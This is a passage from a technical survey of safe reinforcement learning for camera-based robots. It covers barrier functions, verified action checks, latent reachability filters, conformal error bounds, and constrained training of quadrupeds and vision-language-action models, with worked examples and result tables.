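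LAMBDA's five models offer some protection, since one may predict a hazard that the others miss. But LAMBDA builds all five from the weights a single network passes through during training, so they share the same training data. If that network never learned to recognise a certain obstacle, all five models may predict that the path is clear. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model's confidence can be accurate on average but wrong for the plans the planner selects.

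Safe SLAC never trains its policy on long simulated trajectories, so it avoids the errors they introduce. It still depends on the latent state *z*, so if *z* omits a hazard, neither the policy nor the safety critic can account for it. If collisions followed, Safe SLAC's multiplier would respond because it uses real costs, while LAMBDA's might not because it uses predicted costs.

Even a perfect model would not guarantee safety. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the actual simulator in place of a learned model, again with 15-step plans but without critics. It still struggled to stay safe on PointButton1, which they attribute to the short horizon. A robot may therefore enter a hazard even when its world model predicted every step of the plan correctly, because the plan ended too soon.

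Final costs don't distinguish between these causes. An engineer would need to record the latent state, the predicted cost of the chosen plan and the action the robot took, then compare them with what happened. If the predicted cost was low and the real cost high, the state or the prediction was wrong. If the predicted cost was high, the fault lies in the planner or the limit. Wang and colleagues found few experiments that trace a memory error to its consequences.

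### World models since SafeDreamer

PIGDreamer (2025), discussed by Wang and colleagues, uses privileged information in training to improve decisions when the agent sees only part of the state. This could teach the latent state to track a hidden hazard, because the simulator can give the model the hazard's position even when no image shows it. The deployed robot still has to infer that position from its images, and the evidence for PIGDreamer comes from simulation.

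*VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a DreamerV3 driving model entirely on recorded data. The model predicts the cost and also the probability that a situation is safe. Learning from recordings avoids accidents during training, but the recordings may contain few dangerous actions, leaving the model to extrapolate their consequences. The input is a bird's-eye view of the road, so the model needs to retain less information from earlier frames than it would with a single forward camera. *SafeDojo* (2026) extends the approach to vision-language-action models, using a world model that generates video.

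Most of the results for Safe SLAC, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer come from flat arenas with simple, brightly coloured objects. HASARD's darkened rooms and hidden delivery zones would be a much harder test of a latent state's memory, but Tomilin and colleagues include only model-free methods in their main comparisons on HASARD and CRAX.

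## Can violations be prevented at every step, including during training?

A cost budget limits only the average cost, so preventing every violation requires a rule that applies to each action, including the random ones an untrained robot tries first. Control engineers have such rules for systems whose state they can measure. One image-based method completed training without an unsafe action, but in simple simulated scenes and with a reliable object detector. Other methods reduce violations, or give a probability of avoiding them that holds only if hard-to-check conditions are met.

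### Barrier functions

A barrier function, *h*, gives every state a number that is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is unsafe. The safety rule limits how fast this number may fall. If it may shrink by at most 20% per step, then

$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ 0.8\,h(s_t)$$

If *h* is 0.5 in the current state, it must be at least 0.4 in the next. The robot may take an action that leads to 0.45 but not one that leads to 0.3, even though that state would still be safe. If *h* drops as far as the rule allows at every step, it falls to 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on, but never reaches zero. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the rule therefore stays safe.

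This only works if every safe state has at least one allowed action. For a fast robot, the distance to the hazard minus the stopping distance is a better choice of *h* than the distance to the hazard alone, which even full braking may reduce by more than 20% in one step. The robot in the earlier braking example needs 0.25 metres to stop, so at 0.75 metres from a hazard it has *h* = 0.5. Full braking reduces the distance to the hazard and the stopping distance equally, so *h* stays the same and braking is always allowed.

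Applying the rule requires the function *h*, the current state and a prediction of the next state, none of which a camera image provides directly.

### A barrier from depth images

*RNBF* (2025) gets the barrier from geometry and doesn't learn a policy. It uses RGB-D images to build a signed distance field, which gives the distance from any point to the nearest surface, and refines the field as new images arrive. An existing controller can then use the distance as a barrier. If a slow robot has a radius of 0.25 metres and its centre is 0.6 metres from the nearest surface, *h* is 0.35, and the 20% rule lets the robot come at most 7 centimetres closer in the next step. When *h* has fallen to 0.05, the limit is 1 centimetre.

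This approach has no trial-and-error phase in which the robot could hit things. But a distance field represents only solid surfaces and treats them all as hazards, so it can't mark a painted line or a wet floor as off-limits, and it would stop a robot from pushing a box. It also contains the depth camera's errors, including undetected glass.

### Learning a barrier from colour images

Zhan and colleagues learn the barrier from RGB images instead. They train a network, *B*, on the latent states of a world model, and want it to be positive for safe states, negative for unsafe ones, and to satisfy

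$$B(z_t)-B(z_{t-1})+\alpha\,B(z_t)>0$$

If *α* multiplies its input by 0.25, this rearranges to *B*(*z<sub>t</sub>*) > 0.8 *B*(*z*<sub>*t*−1</sub>), which is almost exactly the 20% rule. The rule also applies to a robot already inside a hazard. From a value of −0.5, the next value has to be above −0.4, which pushes the robot back towards safety.

Training turns each of the three conditions into a penalty. For the condition above, the penalty is

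$$\max\big(0,\ \eta-[\,B(z_t)-B(z_{t-1})+\alpha B(z_t)\,]\big)$$

where *η* is a small margin. With a margin of 0.05, moving from 0.5 to 0.45 incurs no penalty, while moving from 0.5 to 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.175. Each update adjusts the barrier and the policy together, to reduce the penalties and raise the predicted reward. The updates use trajectories simulated in the world model.

The result is weaker than a true barrier function. No program checks an action before the robot carries it out, and training can trade some penalty for reward. The condition also applies to the average predicted next state, so an action that usually ends safely may satisfy it even if the action sometimes ends in a hazard. Zhan and colleagues call the function "barrier-like" and acknowledge that it gives no formal guarantee, because the camera shows only part of the state.

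On all six SG6 tasks, Zhan and colleagues' final policies had lower costs than those of LAMBDA and Safe SLAC, with similar rewards on most. The total cost during training was also lower on every task except PointGoal2. They present these results as plots, which show nonzero costs.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the barrier. Zhan and colleagues aim for as few violations as possible, so if LAMBDA and Safe SLAC kept their usual budget of 25, part of the difference comes from the stricter target. The comparison also lacks an agent with the same world model and policy training but no barrier.

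### A verified check on every action

Nathan Hunt and colleagues do check each action before the agent carries it out. Their method, VSRL, from *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, works as follows:

1. An object detector estimates the positions of the hazards and the agent from the image.
2. A monitor tests the proposed action against a formula that uses these positions.
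3. If the action fails, the program picks another at random from those that pass.
4. The agent receives the resulting image and reward, and PPO trains the policy as usual.

In step 3, the program chooses the substitute action at random to give the agent a reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. If the program always substituted the same safe action, the agent could not tell an unsafe proposal from a safe one. Random substitutes make the outcome of an unsafe proposal less predictable, and Hunt and colleagues expect the agent to learn to avoid that unpredictability.

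The formula comes from a mathematical proof completed before training. Hunt and colleagues write down how the agent and the hazards can move, and use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion, to verify which actions keep the agent safe. Their simplest example is like the braking check described earlier, but also allows for the time until the robot's next decision. With the terms rearranged, the robot may choose an acceleration *a* for the next control interval *T* only if

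$$\hat d-\varepsilon\ >\ vT+\tfrac12 aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

where *d̂* is the estimated distance, *ε* is an allowance for detection error, *v* is the speed and *b* is the strongest braking. The first two terms on the right are the distance covered during the interval, and the last is the distance needed to stop afterwards.

For example, a robot might travel at 1 metre per second and brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, with an interval of 0.1 seconds and an allowance of 0.1 metres. Accelerating at 1 metre per second squared requires an estimated distance of more than 0.51 metres. Holding the speed requires 0.45 metres, and full braking requires 0.35 metres. At an estimated 0.48 metres, the robot may hold its speed or brake, but not accelerate.

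Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with ordinary PPO in four simulated environments. The table gives the median of at least four runs, with unsafe actions counted over the whole of training:

| Task | PPO: reward | PPO: unsafe actions | VSRL: reward | VSRL: unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting crosses, avoiding circles | 10.5 | 7,500 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Following another car | 529 | 13,983 | 967 | 0 |
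| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 3,733 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Clearing up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | 3,819 | −0.225 | 0 |

The check barely reduced the agent's reward, and in the car-following task the reward nearly doubled. In the last task, hitting an obstacle removes it and scatters new messes, which the agent is rewarded for clearing up. The agent could therefore get more reward by acting unsafely, but the check prevents this no matter how large the reward is.

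These scenes are much simpler than a camera view of a room because they are two-dimensional and each kind of object always looks the same. Hunt and colleagues could therefore train the detector from one picture of each safety-relevant object and one background, by pasting the objects onto it at random positions.

### What the proof needs

Hunt and colleagues prove that every state the agent reaches is safe if four assumptions hold:

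- The detector never places an object more than *ε* from its true position, and the maximum number of objects is known.
- The agent starts in a safe state, and after any series of safe actions it still has a safe action available.
- The model of the surroundings allows for every movement that can really happen.
- The model of the controller allows for every effect the agent's actions can really have.

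The theorem guarantees safety for the positions that the detector reports. This guarantee extends to the true positions only if the formula leaves enough room for detection errors, as the allowance *ε* does in the example above.

Hunt and colleagues call the assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems", which seems too generous for the first one. It has to hold in every image, so a detector that is accurate on average doesn't satisfy it, and no finite set of test images can establish it. Their own detector reports an object only if its confidence reaches 0.5, so a hazard that scores 0.49 goes unreported and the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't apply when a hazard is behind the robot. The second assumption fails if a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van when the robot is too close to stop.

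A second theorem shows that if a learning algorithm would find the highest-reward policy without the check, then with the check it finds the highest-reward policy among those the check allows. An overcautious formula can still reduce reward by ruling out harmless actions.

### Finding the point of no return

Some failures are difficult to define with a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. A spill is easy to recognise in a picture, but nobody has a practical equation for how a soft bag and hundreds of sweets will move. Once the sweets are on the table, it is too late to act, so the robot has to recognise the earlier moment after which a spill is unavoidable.

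Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, finds such moments. It starts from a margin, *ℓ*, which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures. It then calculates a value, *V*, the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it does its best to stay safe from now on:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows action *a*. Suppose the bag is upright, with a margin of 0.6, and the robot's three possible actions lead to values of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The best of these is −0.1, so the present state also has a value of −0.1. Nothing has spilled, but a spill is now inevitable. If one action led to 0.3 instead, the value would be 0.3 and the robot could still save the bag.

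Unlike a safety critic's prediction, *V* doesn't depend on the current policy, so it works with any policy, including a human operator's. A safety filter built on *V* lets the policy act until the next state would be close to one from which a violation is unavoidable, then substitutes the action with the highest value.

Nakamura and colleagues replace both unknown parts of the equation with learned ones. A world model predicts the next latent state, and a classifier trained on labelled images supplies the margin. They then use reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate *V*. For this they need a discount factor, *γ*, and train on

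$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

Discounting can make a state look safe even when failure is unavoidable. If the margin is 0.6, the best next value is −0.05 and *γ* is 0.9, the state's value is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = 0.015. The filter therefore needs a threshold above zero. Nakamura and colleagues use 0.4 in simulated manipulation and 0.3 on the real arm, though the reasons they give are numerical errors and delays.

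### Tests of the latent filter

Nakamura and colleagues checked the learned value against an exact answer by simulating a car that moves at a constant 1 metre per second and has to steer around a circular obstacle. Because the car can't brake and its tightest turning circle has a radius of 0.8 metres, a collision can become unavoidable well before it happens. The filter received a 128 × 128 image and the car's heading. It wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A version with exact state readings wrongly classed 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe, so the image-based filter was more cautious.

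The car was also started from 250 states in which a perfect controller could always avoid the obstacle. The image-based controller succeeded in 240 of them, and the controller with exact readings succeeded in 246. Using images therefore added only six failures, in a task with one obstacle and 2,000 recorded trajectories for training.

A harder simulation had a robot arm lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The filter's value turned negative as the blocks began to tip, halfway through one recorded failure, while the classifier alone detected the failure only after they had fallen. Over 50 trials per method, the results were:

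| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Predicted risk, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Predicted risk, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The two middle rows show results for a critic that predicts the risk of failure and blocks any action whose risk is above a limit. With the stricter limit, the arm was about as safe as with the reachability filter but hardly ever finished the task. The reachability filter's main advantage was therefore that it interfered less with the task. It still let the arm knock over a block in one trial out of five, and with 50 trials, the drop from 18 failures to 10 could partly be chance.

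For the Skittles test, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy. It learned from people lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, so the demonstrations never showed a spill. With an open bag, the policy spilled in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in four with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 trials both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't make a good policy worse.

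The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and feel more like paper. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented these bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the world model had never learned how they move. If so, the filter was predicting their motion as if they were Skittles bags.

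### Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

A filter could avoid this kind of mistake by recognising when its world model is out of its depth. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) overrides the policy under either of two conditions:

$$D(z,a)>\epsilon\qquad\text{or}\qquad V(z')\le\delta$$

The first condition applies when predictions about the proposed action differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the training data contained few similar cases. The second is the usual test for whether the system is close to a state from which it can't avoid failure. Training the value function also assigns unfamiliar transitions a fixed negative margin, as if they were failures. The filter therefore steers away from unfamiliar situations in advance, as well as from spills and collisions.

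Disagreement among the predictions is an imperfect sign of unfamiliarity. If the encoder gives a bag of M&M's almost the same latent state as a bag of Skittles, the predictions may all agree and be wrong. A low disagreement threshold makes the robot refuse harmless new situations, but raising it lets the robot act on less reliable predictions.

This kind of filter is hard to use early in training, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar can't learn much. *ActSafe* (2025) instead sends the robot where the world model's predictions are uncertain. Like LAMBDA, it combines optimism about exploration with pessimism about cost, so it uses only policies that stay within the cost budget under pessimistic predictions. Its proof of safety during training assumes a safe initial policy, a well-calibrated model, and dynamics and costs that change smoothly. The proof doesn't cover the version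 for images, which is a practical approximation. Even the proven version allows some unsafe steps, because it limits only the expected cost.

### Planning with calibrated error bounds

Another way to handle a model's errors is to measure how large they usually are and leave a safety margin of that size. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) does this with SLS², a planner that works in the latent space of a world model. The planner chooses the actions itself, so there is no separate policy to correct.

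The error bound comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only a set of held-out examples. Suppose engineers have compared 100 predictions with what really happened and sorted the errors by size. They want a bound that the next error will stay within 95% of the time. The right choice is the error with rank

$$\lceil (100+1)\times 0.95\rceil=\lceil 95.95\rceil=96$$

so the bound is the 96th smallest. If the new error comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no larger than the 96th is therefore at least 96/101, or just over 95%. The 95th smallest would give only 94%. This reasoning requires no assumption about the shape of the errors or the quality of the model. A poor model simply gets a larger bound.

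A large error at any step of a plan can cause a violation, so SLS² divides the permitted failure rate among the steps. For a ten-step plan with a total rate of 5%, each step gets 0.5%. With 100 held-out errors, the bound would have to be the 101st smallest, since ⌈101 × 0.995⌉ = 101. There is no 101st error, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires at least 199 errors. Nath and colleagues had between 80,000 and 200,000 recorded transitions per task. They used half to learn in which directions the errors tend to be larger and the other half to set the bound.

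The planner then calculates how far the errors could push the robot off course. For example, the latent state might be a single number, with an error of at most 0.05 per step and a controller that corrects half of any deviation at the next step. The deviation is then at most 0.05 after one step, 0.075 after two and 0.0875 after three, and it never exceeds 0.1. Without corrections, it could reach 0.15 after three steps and keep growing. The range of possible states around the plan is called a tube. SLS² chooses the plan and the corrections together so that the whole tube stays in the region that a classifier labels safe.

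Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier similarly. They run it on held-out images of violations and note any that it scores as safe. The planner then treats a state as safe only if its score reaches a threshold set above the scores of most of these violations. A further constraint keeps the tube inside a region of latent space that contains about 90% of the calibration data.

### What the SLS² guarantee covers

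The theorem gives a minimum probability that the robot's latent states and actions stay inside the tube for the length of one plan, which was 5 to 10 steps in the safety tests. It does not give a probability for a whole episode, because the planner makes a new plan after every step. Nath and colleagues set the permitted failure rate to 10% in two tasks and 40% in the third. If these are the total rates for a plan, the minimum probability is 90% in those two tasks and 60% in the third.

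Several things could make even this figure wrong:

- **The errors may come from a different source.** The held-out errors come from recorded expert behaviour, while the new ones come from states that the planner chose. A change of lighting or a heavier object would also invalidate the bound. Staying in a familiar region of latent space helps, but an unfamiliar scene can have a familiar latent state, as the M&M's may have had.
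- **The model is not a straight line.** To calculate the tube, SLS² replaces the learned model with a linear approximation around the plan. The theorem includes the learned model's errors but not those of the approximation.
- **The classifier can be wrong.** A tube can lie entirely in the region classified as safe and still include a real violation. The calibration limits how often the classifier misses violations in images like the held-out ones. A planner looking for a short route may be drawn to exactly the violations that the classifier misses.

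In practice, SLS² did better than the theorem promises. Nath and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks with 35 start and goal conditions each. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to avoid certain angles. In Cube, an arm moves a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres. In Rope, two arms move a rope over a bump without touching it. The table gives the share of trials with no violation:

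| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same planner without tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Latent reachability filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Planner without constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The comparison between the first two rows is the most informative, because those planners differ only in whether they leave room for model errors. Leaving room made a large difference in Cube and Rope. It reduced task performance only slightly, with SLS² reaching the goal in 89% of Rope trials and the planner without tubes in 92%. But 35 trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%.

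The reachability filter's results are harder to interpret. In Rope it did worse than no filter, which Nath and colleagues attribute to a value function that did not separate safe states from unsafe ones. They reimplemented the filter on their own world model and set its threshold to zero, whereas Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 or 0.4. A higher threshold makes the filter intervene earlier, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

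SLS² is also slow. On a powerful graphics card, it took 0.36 seconds to choose an action in Reacher and Cube and 0.65 seconds in Rope, while the Cube and Rope recordings have one step every 0.05 seconds. This delay is a problem for a real robot, which can't be paused mid-motion like a simulator while the planner runs. Nath and colleagues ran their planner on two real robot arms holding a rope, but without the safety constraints.

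### Where the safety labels come from

Every method needs some source of information about what counts as unsafe. The source largely determines whether the robot has to experience violations in order to avoid them:

| Method | Source of the safety labels | Violations needed for learning |
|---|---|---|
| RNBF | Depth images; every solid surface is a hazard | None |
| Zhan and colleagues | A safety detector in the environment, then a network that learns to predict its output | Yes, during exploration |
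| VSRL | A formula written by people, applied to detected objects | None if the assumptions hold |
| Latent reachability filter | The simulator's exact state, or people labelling video frames | Yes, in the recorded data |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | Failure labels, plus disagreement between predictions | Yes, in the recorded data |
| ActSafe | The cost returned by the environment | Some, within the budget |
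| SLS² | Rules applied to the simulator's exact state | None; the simulator draws the unsafe scenes |

VSRL avoids violations from the first step because people specify in advance what the hazards look like and how they move. Zhan and colleagues' robot has to learn this by entering hazards, and it needs a safety detector that recognises each violation as it happens. They suggest that the detector could combine several sensors.

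The latent reachability filter falls between these two. It learns its value function entirely inside a frozen world model, so this stage of training causes no accidents. But the world model can predict spills only if its training data include them. For the Skittles test, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 safe lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets on the table, then labelled the failures by hand. They suggest that a vision-language model could be used for the labelling instead.

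Spilling sweets 150 times to collect examples of violations is harmless, but examples of hazards such as hitting a pedestrian would have to come from a simulator, as they do in SLS². Nath and colleagues placed the simulated arm or rope in forbidden positions and rendered images of them, which gave them as many examples of violations as of safe states without any accidents. They then ran their classifier on images from the same simulator. On a real robot, the classifier would receive camera images instead, and its errors on held-out simulator images would no longer give a valid bound.

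## Do these policies work on real robots and in large pretrained models?

Researchers have tested camera-based policies trained with safety constraints on a small four-legged robot and on robot arms, and most attempts succeeded. But the trials number in the tens, and researchers more often counted finished tasks or visible accidents than measured the safety costs that training limited. Large pretrained policies complete many household tasks in simulation, though they often hit or damage something in the process.

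### Training with privileged information

A simulator can provide exact positions with very little computation, but rendering camera images for thousands of robots is slow. Many robotics teams therefore train in two stages. A teacher policy first learns from privileged information, such as a map of ground height around the robot. A student policy then learns to act from camera images, usually by imitating the actions the teacher would take in the same situations. After training, only the student runs on the robot.

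Imitation works well if the images contain everything the teacher reacts to. Suppose a wheeled robot approaches a blind corner, with a hazard just behind it in one episode out of five. The teacher has the hazard's position, so it takes the corner at 1 metre per second when the way is clear and at 0.2 when it isn't. The student gets the same image in both cases. If training minimises the squared difference between the two speeds, the student settles on the average:

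$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.2=0.84\ \text{metres per second}$$

Braking at 2 metres per second squared, the student needs about 18 centimetres to stop, so it hits any hazard that comes into view closer than that. The teacher never collided and would meet any cost budget. The imitation loss contains no cost term, so it does not train the student to slow down further.

A good camera policy would slow down at every blind corner or swing wide to look round it. The teacher never demonstrates this because it doesn't need to look. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to imitation and gives three reasons why images may lack information the teacher used: obstacles hide parts of the scene, the camera's view is narrow, and images can arrive late.

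A designer can instead give the privileged information to the critic, which the robot doesn't need after training. At the blind corner, the critic rates high speed well when the way is clear and badly when it isn't. The policy can't distinguish these cases, so training pushes it towards the action with the best average rating across both, including the collisions. But the true state alone doesn't include whether the robot has already looked round the corner, so a critic that receives only that state may undervalue looking.

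### SoloParkour: a quadruped trained from depth images

Solo-12 is a light research robot with 3D-printed shells and exposed electronics, so a bad fall can break it. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained it to climb, leap and crawl through obstacle courses, with a reward for moving in a commanded direction. That reward alone produces movements beyond the real robot's abilities, so they added constraints of the form

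$$\Pr\left[c_i(s,a)>0\right]\le \epsilon_i$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit *i*, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is the share of steps on which it may do so.

The constraints limit the torque, speed, acceleration and position of each joint, and the force on each foot. The knees and body must not touch the terrain. Other constraints concern the robot's heading and walking style. Most of these apply to the robot's own body rather than to hazards around it, but the robot still has to see a step to avoid hitting it with its knees.

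Training uses no Lagrange multiplier. Its method, called constraints as terminations, treats each violation as a chance that the episode ends there:

$$\delta=\max_i\ p_i\,\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\max(0,\,c_i)}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>max</sup> is a running average of the largest recent violations, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the highest termination probability that constraint *i* can cause. Suppose *p<sub>i</sub>* is 0.25 and the robot exceeds a torque limit by 40% of the recent maximum. Then *δ* is 0.1, and the reward at that step and every later one counts for only 90% of its value. A second violation of the same size reduces this to 81%. (The paper takes the square root of each violation first, which the example leaves out.)

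For collisions of the knees or body and for excessive foot forces, *p<sub>i</sub>* is 1 throughout training, so a large violation can remove all remaining reward. For the other constraints, *p<sub>i</sub>* rises during training, which lets the robot discover agile movements before the penalties become stricter. The penalty for a given violation also increases as the worst violations shrink, because *c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>max</sup> falls. The permitted share *ε<sub>i</sub>* doesn't appear in the formula for *δ*, so a designer can't set the violation rate directly and has to adjust *p<sub>i</sub>* and see what rate results.

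In the first stage, a teacher learns with PPO from joint and body readings, a height map of the surrounding ground and the height of any obstacle overhead. The trained teacher then runs the courses again while the simulator records depth images. In the second stage, the camera policy learns by reinforcement learning, with half of each training batch drawn from the teacher's recordings and half from the policy's own attempts. The policy loses reward if it takes an obstacle too fast because it can't see what is behind the obstacle, so training can correct the mistake.

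The camera policy takes 48 × 48 depth images as input and uses a recurrent network to retain information from earlier ones. Its critic receives the privileged state. Training both stages took less than 20 hours on one graphics card, partly because the second stage reuses each rendered image many times.

In simulation, the camera policy did about as well as its teacher on hurdles, steps and crawling, and slightly worse on leaps. It beat three imitation-based methods at almost every level of difficulty. Policies trained with two of those methods often jumped too weakly or walked into the gap. The third method, which reconstructed the teacher's map from depth images, did poorly at climbing and crawling, where obstacles hide part of the terrain. These failures fit the objection to imitation, although leaping also requires exact timing, which a student may copy badly even with a full view of the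 terrain.

On most levels, the camera policy exceeded the torque limit on fewer than 4% of steps and the body-tilt limit on fewer than 10%. The imitation methods had similar rates, so this comparison doesn't show that imitation causes more violations. However, it includes only runs in which the robot crossed the whole course. Chane-Sane and colleagues left out the other runs to avoid counting extreme states such as falling, but any difference between the methods that the comparison missed would show up in those runs.

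With the constraints removed from the second stage only, the robot crossed more terrain but violated the limits much more often. Half of the camera policy's training data still came from a teacher that had learned under the constraints, so a safe teacher was not enough to keep the policy within its limits.

The policy then ran on the physical Solo-12 without further training. Chane-Sane and colleagues tested policies from two training runs, ten times each per obstacle. The robot climbed a 40-centimetre step, about 1.5 times its standing height, in 17 of 20 attempts. It leapt a 35-centimetre gap in 14 of 20 and crawled under an obstacle 20 centimetres above the ground in all 20. With so few attempts, the true success rate for leaping could be from about 46% to 88%.

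These tests also exposed a missing constraint. The policy respected the motor limits but probably drew more current than the batteries could supply, and Chane-Sane and colleagues think this damaged the batteries during the experiments. Neither the simulator nor the constraints included battery current, so training did not penalize the policy for drawing too much.

### FOCUS: from exact states to RGB-D

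Grigorov, Darvish and Vijaykumar (2026), in *FOCUS*, combine the two stages in a single PPO run. One policy can act either from the privileged state or from a 128 × 128 RGB-D image, and the critic always estimates rewards from the privileged state. Before each practice run, the program chooses the input at random. The probability of choosing the image is at most

$$\lambda=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{k}\right)$$

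where *k* measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the two inputs, and *ε* is the permitted difference. If the difference is twice as large as permitted, at most half the practice runs use images. The program applies this rule to the average difference and to its 90th percentile, and uses the lower result.

On five simulated manipulation tasks, policies using RGB-D images succeeded 93% of the time on average, compared with 71% for the best alternative on each task. On the hardest task, picking up and placing blocks, the rates were 86% and 47%. A simpler version that raised the share of images on a fixed schedule reached 95% on that task but learned more slowly, so the adaptive rule seems to improve training speed more than final performance. Each result averages only two training runs.

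FOCUS imposes no safety constraint. Its "budget" limits disagreement between the two inputs, and its training objective contains no separate cost. A hazard that the camera can't show would cause disagreement, but if it affected fewer than one step in ten, the 90th percentile of disagreement might not reflect it. Training also pulls the two sets of action probabilities together, which could bring back the problem at the blind corner. Grigorov and colleagues did not test FOCUS on a physical robot, and they note that errors in real sensors, lighting and physics would need to be handled separately.

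### Constrained training of a pretrained policy

A vision-language-action model usually starts by copying recorded demonstrations, which show it how to complete a task but contain few examples of what happens when a robot arm hits something. *SafeDojo* tests models with seven billion parameters. They take a 256 × 256 colour image and an instruction such as "Put the bowl on the plate", and output eight small arm movements at a time.

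Constrained reinforcement learning can then train the model further as it attempts tasks in a simulator, using the Lagrangian method as for any other policy. SafeVLA (2025) does this without a world model, so it learns about collisions by colliding in the simulator. In the SafeDojo team's tests, one SafeVLA model had collided in 4,282 attempts by the end of training.

SafeDojo trains the policy inside a world model that generates video. For each group of eight movements, the world model predicts the next eight frames. One network scores these frames for success. A second network, the safety head, uses the current latent state and the proposed movements to estimate the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The team trained these parts on 1,500 recorded simulator attempts for each set of four tasks, half of them with collisions. Training the policy required no further collisions.

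The cost of an imagined attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. Averaging only the riskiest steps prevents the safe steps in a long attempt from diluting a short collision. But if the safety head assigns contact a probability of 1 on three steps and 0 on all others, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within budget. The tests are stricter than the training because they count any contact as unsafe.

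SafeDojo also needs no critic. The model makes 16 imagined attempts from the same starting image, and training compares them with each other:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}-\eta\,\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* and *c<sub>i</sub>* are the reward and cost of attempt *i*, the bars mark group averages, the *σ* terms are standard deviations, and *η* is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose an attempt is one standard deviation above average in reward and two above average in cost. With *η* at 0.2, its score is 0.6 and its actions become more likely. With *η* at 0.6, its score is −0.2 and they become less likely. If all 16 attempts hit the obstacle equally hard, the cost term is zero for each, and no value of *η* can teach the model to avoid it.

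The multiplier has little time to adjust, so its starting value matters a lot. Its step size is 0.05, so an average cost 0.1 over budget raises it by 0.005 per update, and training lasts only 20 to 100 updates. On one task, the policy succeeded without contact in 38% of attempts when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The team used 0.2, and this task also counts towards the main results. In a separate test that started from 0.3, adjusting the multiplier gave 48% and keeping it fixed gave 46%. A designer still has to find a good penalty by trial, which a Lagrange multiplier is supposed to make unnecessary.

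### Safer, or better at the task?

The SafeDojo team compared methods on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects around obstacles. It also tested them on physical Franka arms, with a box in the arm's usual path. The table gives percentages for the simulated level used in training and for the physical tests:

| Method | Simulated: finished | Simulated: finished without contact | Simulated: no collision, finished or not | Robot: finished | Robot: finished without contact |
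|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 20 | 10 |
| AEGIS, a safety filter | 32.4 | 28.5 | 81.5 | 18 | 16 |
| WMPO, a world model without constraints | 60.6 | 44.9 | 64.4 | 52 | 18 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 40 | 36 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 | 53.3 | 72.8 | 76 | 70 |

In simulation, SafeDojo's rate of completing tasks without a collision was 8 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. Its rate of avoiding collisions was only 1.5 points higher, so most of its advantage came from completing more tasks. On a second level with obstacles in new places, the two completed tasks without a collision at almost the same rate, and SafeDojo collided slightly more often. AEGIS, which corrects the arm's movements with a barrier function, had the fewest collisions but completed the fewest tasks.

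The physical results favour constrained training much more clearly. Of the constrained methods, SafeDojo finished 38 of 50 attempts, 35 of them without touching the box, and SafeVLA finished 20, 18 of them without contact. WMPO and WoVR, two world-model methods without constraints, finished 26 and 33, but only 9 and 11 of those were free of contact. About nine in ten successes were therefore safe with constraints, compared with about one in three without them.

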